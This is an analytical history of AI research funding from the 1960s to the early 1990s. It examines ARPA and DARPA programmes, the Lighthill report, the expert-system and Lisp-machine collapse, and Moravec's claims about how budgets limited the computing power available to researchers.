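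The mathematical results came too late to have influenced IBM's report. Sponsors in general also didn't act as if they knew the methods would fail. In the 1980s they spent heavily on expert systems, which were symbolic programs, and they would hardly have returned to symbolic AI on that scale if they had understood its limits by the 1970s. Sponsors could also refuse to fund a thinking machine without refusing to fund work that might produce another LISP.

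### Did earlier money create the interest?

The other objection is that researchers were interested in AI because sponsors were already funding it. The National Research Council says the size of the AI research community depended largely on public investment.

The same thing has happened in biomedicine. An interviewee in Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants* recalls that as NIH budgets grew, universities trained many more scientists than the money could support. The share of applications funded fell from 60% in the 1950s to 10% in 2025. Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For* reports that after the NIH budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, laboratories came under pressure to cut staff. The NIH itself cut the number of its principal investigators, the scientists who lead projects, by 9%. Money can therefore attract more interest than it can sustain, and the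 surplus appears only once budgets stop growing.

That could have happened in AI in the 1970s, when people whose training ARPA had funded in the 1960s were looking for jobs. It is unlikely to be the full explanation, because most of SIGART's new members probably worked outside the best-funded laboratories. It also doesn't explain why the founders took up AI, since Shannon and Minsky had salaries or university places but nobody was offering them money specifically for AI. The claim that researchers committed before sponsors therefore holds best for the 1950s.

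Some of the apparent interest in AI may also have come from researchers relabeling their work. Galanos found that some specialists tailor their interests and proposals to what the government is funding, while others keep to the older scientific vision. When AI funding rises, a count of AI researchers will include people who have changed only what they call their work.

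## How sponsors raised and cut AI budgets, 1962 to 1993

Writers on AI funding often describe a cycle with six steps:

1. Researchers promise an impressive result within a few years.
2. A sponsor pays for the work.
3. The sponsor sets milestones so that it can check progress.
4. Reviewers find that the results fall short.
5. The sponsor cuts the budget.
6. Researchers give their work a new name and look for money elsewhere.

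Strategic Computing, DARPA's large programme of the 1980s, comes closest to this pattern. Most other cases between 1962 and 1993 lack at least one of its steps, and in several the sponsor had reasons to cut funding that had little to do with how well the research was going.

### ARPA's patronage

When ARPA's computing office began in 1962, it awarded grants based only on what researchers promised. Its first head, Licklider, came from BBN, a military contractor, and had earlier taught at MIT. He funded MIT generously, went back there to run Project MAC, and then returned to ARPA for a second term. Haigh thinks this might seem "a little too cozy" today, but he calls the office's early record spectacular because it supported the beginnings of the internet, computer graphics and time-sharing.

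The laboratories were free to choose their own research. Licklider's idea of AI was broad enough to include theorem proving, pattern recognition and graphics. According to the National Research Council, McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could regard their work in the first 10 to 15 years as essentially free of immediate applications. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, later wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, it had a "wildly indulgent master".

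Much of AI's money also came inside larger programmes such as Project MAC. This probably protected it from cuts, because AI spending was hard to identify in the budget. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts became head of the computing office and set up a formal AI programme with its own budget line. ARPA then had to justify AI to the Defense Department, the administration and Congress, and researchers had to write more reports.

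Haigh gives three reasons why AI was so exposed to the decisions of a few agencies. A handful of laboratories did most of the early work, they needed large and expensive computers, and for decades they produced little that companies could sell. Because computers were so expensive, a group that lost its grant could lose its machine as well. Few other sponsors had a reason to step in, because there was so little to sell.

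The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) opened an AI centre in 1966, where researchers built a mobile robot called Shakey. To make it work, they had to develop methods for planning and machine vision, some of which were still used decades later. The centre nevertheless came under heavy criticism when ARPA's expectations changed.

### Machine translation and the Mansfield Amendment

Machine translation, one of the first fields to benefit from military money, suffered an early and sudden funding cut. Haigh notes that the Defense Department, the NSF and the CIA had together sponsored ALPAC, the panel whose 1966 report ended the field's American funding. When a field's main backers commission its review, one report can end most of its support at once.

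The damage doesn't seem to have spread to AI. SRI opened its AI centre the same year, and ARPA continued its grants to the other laboratories.

Congress made the next change with the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. Sources disagree about its date. The National Research Council identifies it as part of Public Law 91-121, the defence authorisation act that Congress passed on 19 November 1969. Haigh dates a similar restriction on ARPA to 1973 but names no statute, and he may mean a later measure. The 1969 date is better supported, so the amendment can't have been a response to Lighthill's 1973 report.

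The amendment applied to every field and was not aimed at AI. During the Vietnam War, many people worried that the military had too much influence over university science. As a result of the amendment, some of the Defense Department's basic research programmes in computing moved to the NSF, and Roberts and his successors had to defend AI by its immediate use to the armed forces. Some members of Congress questioned why the military was paying for programs that played chess and checkers.

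The law's main effect on AI was to make sponsors ask for a military purpose and evidence of progress. DARPA still started ambitious AI projects, including a large speech programme two years later. Political pressure thus brought milestones into the cycle before any review had found that AI was failing.

### The Lighthill report

Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, asked Lighthill for a survey of AI. According to McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the council was the main funder of British university science and wanted help deciding on requests for AI money. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts that the council was also worried about costs.

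Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer", although the report appeared to be independent. Haigh, who draws on Agar's work, makes the stronger claim that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important British centre for AI. If so, the council had decided on the cut before it ordered the review, which reverses steps 4 and 5.

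But Agar also traces the criticism to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill might therefore have reached the same verdict without being steered. The council may simply have chosen a reviewer who was likely to agree with it.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his survey as the view of a "lay person" after two months of reading, discussion and letters. Agar cites an expenses estimate of 39 full days' work at £12.60 a day.

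Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He supported practical work on automation and the use of computers to study the brain. He opposed the part in between, which was meant to unite the other two in a general science of machine intelligence. Michie had divided the field in almost the same way in the 1960s, into two large areas and a bridge between them. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his division from Michie's, directly or indirectly, and then used it to argue for eliminating the bridge.

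One of Lighthill's technical objections concerned what he called the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. If a program has ten options at each step, looking six steps ahead means checking a million sequences, and looking seven ahead means checking ten million. A computer ten times as fast can therefore look only one step further in the same time. Lighthill argued that this growth had cancelled out the benefit of better computers in theorem proving. He praised SHRDLU, a program that discussed toy blocks, but cautioned against generalising from one success.

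The council published his verdict in *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, with comments by four other scientists. One of them, Roger Needham, basically agreed with Lighthill's conclusions. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had worked on AI at Edinburgh, disagreed only with the emphasis on the brain's hardware over its software. Michie complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too fast and had not consulted enough experts. Lighthill listed about fifty people as sources, including Minsky, McCarthy and Michie himself, though McCarthy points out that the list refers to no specific papers.

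The effect on British AI is easier to see at Edinburgh than across the country. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill defended his own record, claiming that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" by sidelining Michie. A month earlier, Needham and a colleague had recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the laboratory was short of both.

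The Lighthill report prompted the US Defense Department to set up a panel called the American Study Group. Several leading AI researchers sat on it, and according to the National Research Council they raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. Their work informed George Heilmeier, a defence research official who later became director of DARPA. The agency then moved money from robotics to research with a defined military mission. But the Mansfield Amendment had already given DARPA's managers a legal reason to make that change.

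### The speech programme

Roberts launched DARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. By Roberts's account, the committee's chair, J.R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, thought making a computer understand human speech would be impossible.

Here the sponsor had the more ambitious goal, whereas in the usual cycle researchers promise too much and the sponsor believes them. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a second five-year project to follow.

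At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems and BBN demonstrated one. Nobody tested a fourth system, which SRI had built with another contractor. HARPY, one of the Carnegie Mellon systems, came close to the targets, but DARPA dropped the second phase after the dispute over HARPY's testing.

Licklider thought the programme had met its main objectives, but he believed DARPA ended it because it had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Mark Stefik, an AI researcher writing in 1985, cited it as an example of the danger of imposing short-term goals on an immature field. The cut is poor evidence that the methods were failing, because at least one team had come close to the milestone the sponsor had set.

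James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the programme as students at Carnegie Mellon, continued the research elsewhere. The statistical system they developed as students calculated which words were likely to follow one another instead of applying rules of grammar. They moved to IBM in 1975 and founded a company, Dragon Systems, in 1982. The company survived partly on government contracts, including one from DARPA in 1986, and in 1997 it released a program that could transcribe ordinary continuous speech. The National Research Council traces this product directly to work at Carnegie Mellon between 1971 and 1975. The main commercial result therefore came about two decades after DARPA had stopped its programme.

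DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984 and changed how it handled milestones. Its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance, and the teams had their systems evaluated every year. Successful techniques spread quickly to other groups. Critics thought the teams also became more alike, because there was less room for an approach that did badly in its first few evaluations.

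### Fear of Japan

In the 1980s sponsors responded to competition from Japan as well as to promises. Japan announced its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, with AI as a central aim. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and the leading promoter of expert systems, successfully campaigned to present the project as a major threat to the American economy. Haigh recounts that Feigenbaum called for a national plan, "a kind of space shuttle program". Feigenbaum also had a commercial interest in expert systems, since he co-founded three companies.

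Britain responded with the Alvey programme, about ten years after the Lighthill report, and Europe responded with a joint research initiative called ESPRIT. In the United States, DARPA launched Strategic Computing, and companies joined the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium with government backing.

AI now had many more sponsors than in the 1960s, but several of them had started spending at the same time because they feared Japan. Sponsors who share a reason for spending can also lose interest together, so the extra sponsors protected the field less than one might expect.

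The MCC's best-known AI project was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat led. He wanted to give a computer enough everyday knowledge that it could learn the rest by reading, and he estimated that entering this knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. Haigh writes that Lenat received 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Those figures seem very high for one project and may be closer to the totals for the whole consortium. Lenat didn't achieve his original aim, but a private company took over Cyc in 1994 and continued the work.

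### Strategic Computing

DARPA announced Strategic Computing in 1983 and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. The plan was a pyramid in which better chips and computers would support vision, speech and expert systems, and these would lead to machine intelligence at the top. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) describes how two DARPA leaders disagreed about the order of work. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to build the general technology first and let applications follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted to choose military applications and let them drive the research.

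Congress helped settle the dispute by refusing to fund the programme without concrete objectives and milestones. DARPA rewrote its plan in 1983 around three applications: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and a battle management system for the Navy. Most of the money went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors working on software or AI were established defence firms.

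The schedule depended on breakthroughs that nobody had yet made, whereas the Apollo programme could draw on established science. As a hypothetical example, if a plan needs five independent breakthroughs and each has an 80% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Some observers criticised the timetable on the same grounds in the 1980s, warning that one delay low in the pyramid would hold up everything above it.

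The National Research Council gives federal AI spending with and without Strategic Computing. The difference between the two shows how much of the programme's money counted as AI:

| Year | AI spending through Strategic Computing ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 49 |
| 1985 | 63 |
| 1986 | 116 |
| 1987 | 92 |
| 1988 | 115 |

This comes to $435 million over five years. Spending fell by about a fifth in 1987 and then recovered almost completely.

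The dip followed a political shift towards budget cuts. At the end of 1985 Congress cut the Pentagon's research budget, and DARPA lost $47.5 million. The new Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act then required automatic cuts across the government to balance the budget. The Pentagon had to absorb half of the $11.7 billion reduction for 1986. Reagan exempted personnel costs and the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile defence programme, so the rest of the Defense Department's budget had to shrink by more.

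There were also doubts inside DARPA. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, thought the aim of general AI systems had been too ambitious from the start. Researchers struggled to use a system built for one setting in another. A vision system for driving, for example, did not work well in a factory. Amarel moved the programme towards narrower military uses. DARPA stopped trying to build the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987.

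The programme then faded out. According to Salisbury, no annual report or testimony to Congress mentioned it after 1988. A plan for a second phase, from 1990 to 1995, replaced "machine intelligence" in the pyramid with "software", but DARPA never released the plan. This change is the renaming step, although here the sponsor's own planners made it. The agency turned to high-performance computing for problems such as weather modelling.

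Speech recognition and language processing improved a great deal under the programme and moved into military and commercial use. Galanos, in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, draws on the programme's historians, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who judge that it failed to connect its parts into a general intelligent system but that many of the parts ended up in everyday products. The sponsor had pitched the programme to Congress on the basis of specific machines, so the failure was easier to see than the useful components.

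### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Companies invested in AI because they hoped expert systems would replace scarce and expensive specialists, and the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) seemed to have shown that such systems worked. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built XCON for DEC to turn customers' orders for VAX computers into detailed configurations for manufacturing. Its first release had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

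Such claims, and the money from Strategic Computing, attracted investors. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert-systems company in 1983, remembered about one new firm starting each week. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, attributes the mid-1980s surge in AI startups and conference attendance to early successes with expert systems.

Maintaining the systems turned out to be expensive. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the infrastructure and rules of its internal expert systems, according to Haigh. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $5.9 million, or about 15% of the claimed savings. On DEC's own figures, the systems were still well worth having. But a company a tenth of the size might save only $4 million and still need many of the same specialists. Few companies could afford such teams, particularly while a shortage of AI specialists was pushing up wages.

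The rules were also fragile. McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, described expert systems as the first real commercial products of about 25 years of AI research. In the same study, which was available to companies before most of the collapse, the office warned that fixing the systems' weaknesses would require "fundamental breakthroughs".

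Lisp machines were expensive workstations with special processors that efficiently ran LISP, the main programming language of AI. MIT alone produced two companies that sold them. Ordinary workstations, especially those of Sun Microsystems, improved so quickly that customers had little reason to buy a special machine. For example, a Lisp machine that started out four times as fast as an ordinary one would lose its lead in four years if ordinary machines doubled in speed every two years and its maker couldn't afford to keep up. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the collapse of this market to 1987.

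Cheaper hardware ruined these companies but didn't make the software less useful. By 1992, customers could buy 29 expert-system shells (packages into which users load their own rules) for IBM-type personal computers and 11 for the Macintosh. A 1997 review cited by the National Research Council estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use and that the North American market was worth roughly $250 million. Investors had hoped for a much larger market.

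The terms "expert system" and "artificial intelligence" lost favor more than the products they described. Some users began to call expert systems "knowledge-based systems" because the old name implied more ability than the programs had. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1994 article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, says the phrase once "worked magic with venture capitalists" and later became "poison". Companies found it wise to hide that their products used AI.

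### McDermott's warning

Drew McDermott of Yale described much of this in advance, at a panel in 1984. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, published the discussion. He was sketching a worst case for five years later and said that he thought neither it nor a milder version was very likely. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade it was happening "just as described". Some parts of the forecast were much more accurate than others:

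| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles don't work | DARPA gave up the vehicle effort in 1987 and the programme faded out, but speech recognition did well |
| Every startup fails | The Lisp machine market collapsed and many expert-system firms closed, but Gensym, founded in 1986, built a substantial business |
| Large companies lose interest | Many did, but DEC still had 59 people maintaining its systems in 1989 |
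| There is no money for anything connected with AI | Federal spending on AI was still $274 million in 1988, and DARPA kept funding some AI through the 1990s |
| Researchers rename their projects | DARPA's planners and many companies dropped the AI label |

McDermott also imagined Japan's government abandoning the Fifth Generation project at once. Haigh includes the Japanese project in his verdict but gives no details of how it ended.

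The other panellists disagreed about what would happen if AI disappointed people. Roger Schank of Yale worried that large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had little training in the subject. He expected the companies' presidents to complain to senior defence officials when the groups produced too little. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shake-out among computer makers and expert-system firms, but enough successes for government funding to continue and probably grow. He was right about the companies and, for at least the next four years, about total federal funding.

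John McDermott, who built XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would leave. He thought they would learn what the technology could do and adjust their expectations. Some did, which would explain why expert systems were still selling in the 1990s. He gave less thought to customers who understood the technology well and decided it cost too much to maintain.

### Did the cuts of the 1970s cause the crash of the 1980s?

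James Hendler, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that the late-1980s crash stemmed partly from American agencies' cuts to AI funding in the 1970s, according to Wilson's summary in *NLP Meets the World* (2025). Projects the agencies had already approved continued for a while, so the damage appeared five to ten years later. Hendler also blamed AI researchers for having "disowned" expert systems, the part of the field that was succeeding in industry, and said that cheaper hardware had upset the existing order in research.

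The dates fit only partly. With a lag of five to ten years, cuts in 1974 would have hurt the field between 1979 and 1984, when funding and interest were both rising fast. Only cuts from the late 1970s would have taken effect in time for the crash. It is also unclear how large the cuts were, since DARPA's payments to its three main university centres hardly fell. And five to ten years is a long time for approved projects to keep running, given that the whole speech programme lasted five.

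A lag seems more plausible in the supply of researchers than in projects. If laboratories train fewer doctoral students in one decade, there will be fewer experienced researchers in the next. Schank told the 1984 panel about an ARPA representative who complained of having more research money than researchers to spend it on. That fits Hendler's argument, but companies were hiring AI researchers away from universities at the time, which could have caused the same shortage.

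Strategic Computing gives better support for the general idea that spending lags behind sponsors' decisions. The *AI winter* article dates the cancellation of the programme's new AI spending to 1988, yet the programme's recorded AI spending that year was close to its peak. Contracts that DARPA had already signed could explain this. The 1988 total alone would not have revealed DARPA's change of policy.

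### Which explanation fits best

Exaggerated promises appear in almost every case, so they only weakly explain why some budgets fell and others didn't. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store data in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, and startups with university connections sold both. Database companies such as Oracle became very successful because customers could use what they bought. Overselling probably did more harm in AI because the products were harder to use and maintain.

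Politics explains much of what happened to AI funding in the 1970s. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment because of the Vietnam War, and the British council was worried about costs before Lighthill had written anything. Politics also explains the sudden increase in the early 1980s, when fear of Japan made politicians willing to fund AI. It is a less convincing explanation for the end of Strategic Computing, because the program's AI spending dipped after the budget cuts of 1985 and 1986 but had recovered by 1988.

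Competition from cheaper hardware explains the fall of the Lisp machine makers but little else. The low price of Sun's workstations wasn't why DARPA gave up its vehicle, and AI researchers could use cheaper computers too.

The best explanation for the cuts of the late 1980s is that the methods did not scale. Expert systems worked in narrow areas but became harder to maintain as they grew, and vision systems failed outside the settings they were built for. DARPA had hoped that faster computers would solve these problems, but they didn't. Within Strategic Computing, the agency gave up its self-driving vehicle but kept funding speech recognition well into the 1990s, although both projects faced the same budget pressure. The speech researchers used statistical methods that kept improving, and they could prove it every year on tests that DARPA had accepted in advance.

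## How budgets set the computing power researchers had

The statistical speech programs that DARPA kept funding needed a lot of computation, so a laboratory's work was limited by its computer. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon who had been McCarthy's student at Stanford, thought a shortage of computing power had held back the whole field. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he claimed that the computing power available to AI programs had stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) for several decades. Computing became far cheaper over that time, but he said funding fell just as fast.

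If he was right, and if computing power was what AI lacked, larger budgets could have produced results many years earlier. The figures support a standstill of about 15 years rather than the 30 he claimed. Whether faster machines would have helped depends a lot on the kind of AI.

### Moravec's figures

Moravec's argument relies on a simple relation:

compute per project = money per machine × price-performance

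Price-performance is how much computing a dollar buys at a given date. If it doubles while the amount spent on each machine halves, the new computer is as fast as the old one.

The prices below come from *Power and Presence*. The machines and speeds come from Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), a paper from the same period.

| Period | Price of a machine | Typical machine | Speed |
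|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10 million | PDP-1 or PDP-6 | "A good fraction" of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | $1 million | PDP-10 | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | VAX | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | Sun-3 workstation | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | A few thousand dollars | Personal computer | 1 MIPS |

Computer prices could hardly go lower after 1990, so further gains went into speed. By Moravec's count, the typical AI program could use 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

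His two accounts differ on the 1960s. In the paper, he writes that the decade's machines cost only "a few million dollars" and were no longer supercomputers.

The figures are roughly consistent from the mid-1960s onwards. According to Moravec, price-performance doubled every two years until 1980 and every 18 months in the 1980s. That is about 14 doublings between 1965 and 1990, or an 18,000-fold improvement. If the price of a machine fell from $10 million to $3,000, a factor of about 3,300, the power of each machine should have risen about 5.5-fold. This is compatible with a start at "a good fraction" of 1 MIPS. If a machine cost $3 million in 1965, the rise would be 18-fold, which is harder to call a standstill.

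The fall in the cost of AI computers is too small to explain why the power of each machine would have stayed constant from 1960. Over the full 30 years, the same doubling times give a 100,000-fold improvement in computing power per dollar, which is also Moravec's own figure for computers in general. But *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of his chart, shows the cost of an AI computer falling only about 1,000-fold, from millions of dollars to a few thousand. The power of each machine should therefore have risen about 100-fold. For it to have stayed constant, a 1960 machine would have had to cost around $300 million.

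### A check against other data

McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* lists prices and speeds for hundreds of computers, including most of those Moravec names. The last column here divides speed by price.

| Machine | Year | Price ($ million) | MIPS | MIPS per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1956 | 1.71 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| PDP-1 | 1960 | 0.54 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| PDP-10 (KA10) | 1968 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
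| PDP-10 (KI10) | 1972 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| PDP-10 (KL10) | 1975 | 0.90 | 1.47 | 1.6 |
| VAX 11/780 | 1979 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |

On these figures, AI researchers' machines became more than 200 times as fast between 1956 and 1975. Moravec's account omits this growth, nearly all of which came before the mid-1970s.

Speed ratings for such different computers are rough. Anders Sandberg noted in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that MIPS figures depend heavily on the test program and the machine's design. But McCallum also lists the time for one addition, which was 24 microseconds on the IBM 704 and 10 on the PDP-1. A program that only did additions would have run at 0.04 MIPS on the IBM 704 and 0.1 MIPS on the PDP-1, still far below 1 MIPS.

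The computing power available to researchers does seem to have stood still from about 1975 to the late 1980s. A reader commenting on the blog post *relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023) remembers machines getting cheaper, not faster, in the ten years after the KL10. He recalls that the workstations at the end of that period were "back to KL-10 levels of performance for Lisp".

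Even then, individual researchers gained computing power. Many people shared a PDP-10, and Moravec (1978) estimated in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that sharing left each user with about a tenth of its power. Someone who moved from a shared PDP-10 to their own Sun-3 therefore had roughly ten times as much computing power.

The cause of the standstill also differs from the one Moravec emphasised. Total funding for AI seems to have stayed flat in the 1970s, and it rose steeply in the mid-1980s. Meanwhile, the typical machine became much cheaper, and laboratories spread their money over more computers. Moravec partly accepts this, writing that the number of research groups had grown and that researchers "reveled in the luxury" of having their own machines. He also blames habit and a lingering belief that the early computers should have been powerful enough.

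A laboratory with $500,000 could buy one VAX in 1979 or fifty Sun-3s a few years later. The Sun-3s gave it fifty times the total computing power, but its largest single program ran no faster. Buying one big computer instead would not have helped much. In 1983 an Amdahl mainframe cost $1.15 million, as much as 115 Sun-3s, and ran at about 2 MIPS, only about twice as fast as one Sun-3.

### Chess on borrowed computers

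Moravec used computer chess to show what AI could do with better machines. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel sponsored computer chess at some point, because a winning program brought free advertising worth millions of dollars. Sponsorship could cost them little. Moravec recalled that the Control Data and Cray machines used in chess tournaments were just being tested before they went to nuclear weapons laboratories.

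Chess programs improved steadily during the years when he thought the rest of AI had stalled. In 1958 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 "played atrociously". In 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open, running on a Control Data computer about 20 times as fast as earlier chess machines. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion.

By Moravec's figures, the best chess programs rose from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. That is about 23 doublings, so each doubling coincided with a gain of roughly 80 rating points. Some of the gain had other causes, since he also mentions a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions.

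Deep Blue is a poor example of what a borrowed computer could do, because almost all of its power came from 256 special chips that could only play chess. It examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching that speed would have taken about 3 million MIPS. The general-purpose part of Deep Blue supplied only about 1,000 MIPS. Special chips make sense when the task is fixed, but a researcher who is still looking for a method has to keep changing the program.

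Chess also had a method that could turn computing speed into skill. Lighthill had complained that a tenfold faster computer lets a program look only one step further ahead, but in chess that extra step improved play. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, thought chess programs substituted computation for understanding, and compared their tournaments to geneticists racing fruit flies instead of studying inheritance. The chess record is therefore good evidence that hardware limited chess programs, but weak evidence about planning or language, where nobody had a comparable method.

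### McCarthy's objection

Moravec (1976) had made his case for more powerful hardware in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, while still at Stanford. He estimated that human vision performs the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a whole picture of a million points. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. He thought researchers were wasting effort on clever shortcuts that might not exist, when brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known.

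McCarthy called this last claim "simply false" in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough.

His best argument used Moravec's own numbers. If full vision takes 1,000 operations per picture, at 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 should need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture. The new KL10 would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that 160,000 seconds of computer time, so if a brute-force method existed, he could have shown it working slowly.

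This is a strong reply to the claim that the methods were already known, but a weaker argument that speed didn't matter, because researchers find methods by trying many versions. Moravec wrote that he often had to process tens of pictures to see whether a change to his program had helped. At 44 hours each, thirty pictures would take 55 days. Even his fast, simplified program needed hours for such a test, and some promising ideas would have made the test take days or weeks.

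McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" a millionfold increase in computing power, but in 2007 he still thought the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled McCarthy joking that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

### Why researchers may have kept quiet

In 1978 Moravec suggested that another reason colleagues seldom discussed the hardware gap was that admitting it might make AI look impractical and lose funding. He gave no example, so this is one insider's impression.

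The fear was reasonable, because a millionfold gap takes 40 years to close if price-performance doubles every two years. A sponsor who believed this would have had little reason to pay for human-level AI in 1978. Moravec was more optimistic and expected the cost of computing to fall 1,000-fold in ten years. His later figures for doubling times imply that it fell only about 80-fold from 1978 to 1988, so his forecast was too high by a factor of about 12.

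Researchers who say their computers are adequate can't easily ask for better ones. Moravec complained that AI had settled on machines less powerful than necessary. A PDP-10 had cost about half a million dollars when new. The largest scientific computers sold for around $10 million and were about 100 times as fast, so 20 times the money would have bought 100 times the speed.

He had hoped for much more. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million computer chips within about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he could see that nobody would pay for it.

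### What a bigger budget could have bought

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tested Moravec's argument by asking whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best computer that any researcher had. If it depended on the typical computer, Hanson argued, one could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depended on the best one, Moravec needed to show which computer that was.

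Moravec replied that giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have raised the recipients' computing power 100-fold, "about a seven year advantage". But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the remaining researchers would still be ahead. A tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the researchers is ten times as much for each.

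Moravec's seven years come from a formula that works for any budget. If price-performance doubles every D years, then after t years the same money buys 2^(t/D) times as much computing. A project with B times the usual budget has that power at once. The usual project catches up when 2^(t/D) = B, so

years gained = doubling time × log₂(budget multiple)

| Budget multiple | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 2 years |
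|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 10.0 years | 13.3 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 14.9 years | 19.9 years |

Moravec used the one-year doubling time of the late 1990s. He thought doubling took two years in the 1960s and 1970s, so a hundredfold budget would have been worth about 13 years of progress then. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found that computer performance grew by an average of 55% a year between 1940 and 2001. At that rate, performance doubled about every 1.6 years, and the gain would be 10 to 11 years.

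Larger budgets bring diminishing returns. Going from 10 to 100 times the usual budget costs far more than going from 1 to 10 times, but adds the same number of years to a researcher's lead in computing power. This is why Moravec preferred to keep "hacking patiently" rather than campaign for a crash project that might bring AI only a few years sooner. Keeping the lead also requires continued funding, because computers soon become outdated.

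The formula assumes that twice the money buys a computer twice as useful, which was often untrue. The Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, was one attempt to give AI more power. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a version with 4,096 processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS, so two workstations would have matched that. At the rate computing power was then doubling, the Connection Machine put him about a year ahead.

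He also told Hanson that all the money AI had received over several decades wouldn't have bought a serious supercomputer. This can't be right. McCallum lists the Cray-1 of 1978 at $8 million and 86 MIPS, though the speed comes from a test of numerical calculation and may overstate how fast it was for AI work. Its price, not counting running costs, was less than 8% of what the US government spent on AI research in 1984. Buying one would have been much harder for a single laboratory, since it cost about ten times what MIT's AI work had received each year from Project MAC.

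### How many researchers to give up

Concentrating the money also means fewer people looking for ideas. Moravec built a small model of this choice for Hanson. In it, a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year in which the hardware suffices |
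|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Standard | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times | 14 |

He redistributed only the money for machines. If the ten people who remained also received the salaries of the 990 who left, each would have almost 200 times the standard computing power and would gain about another year.

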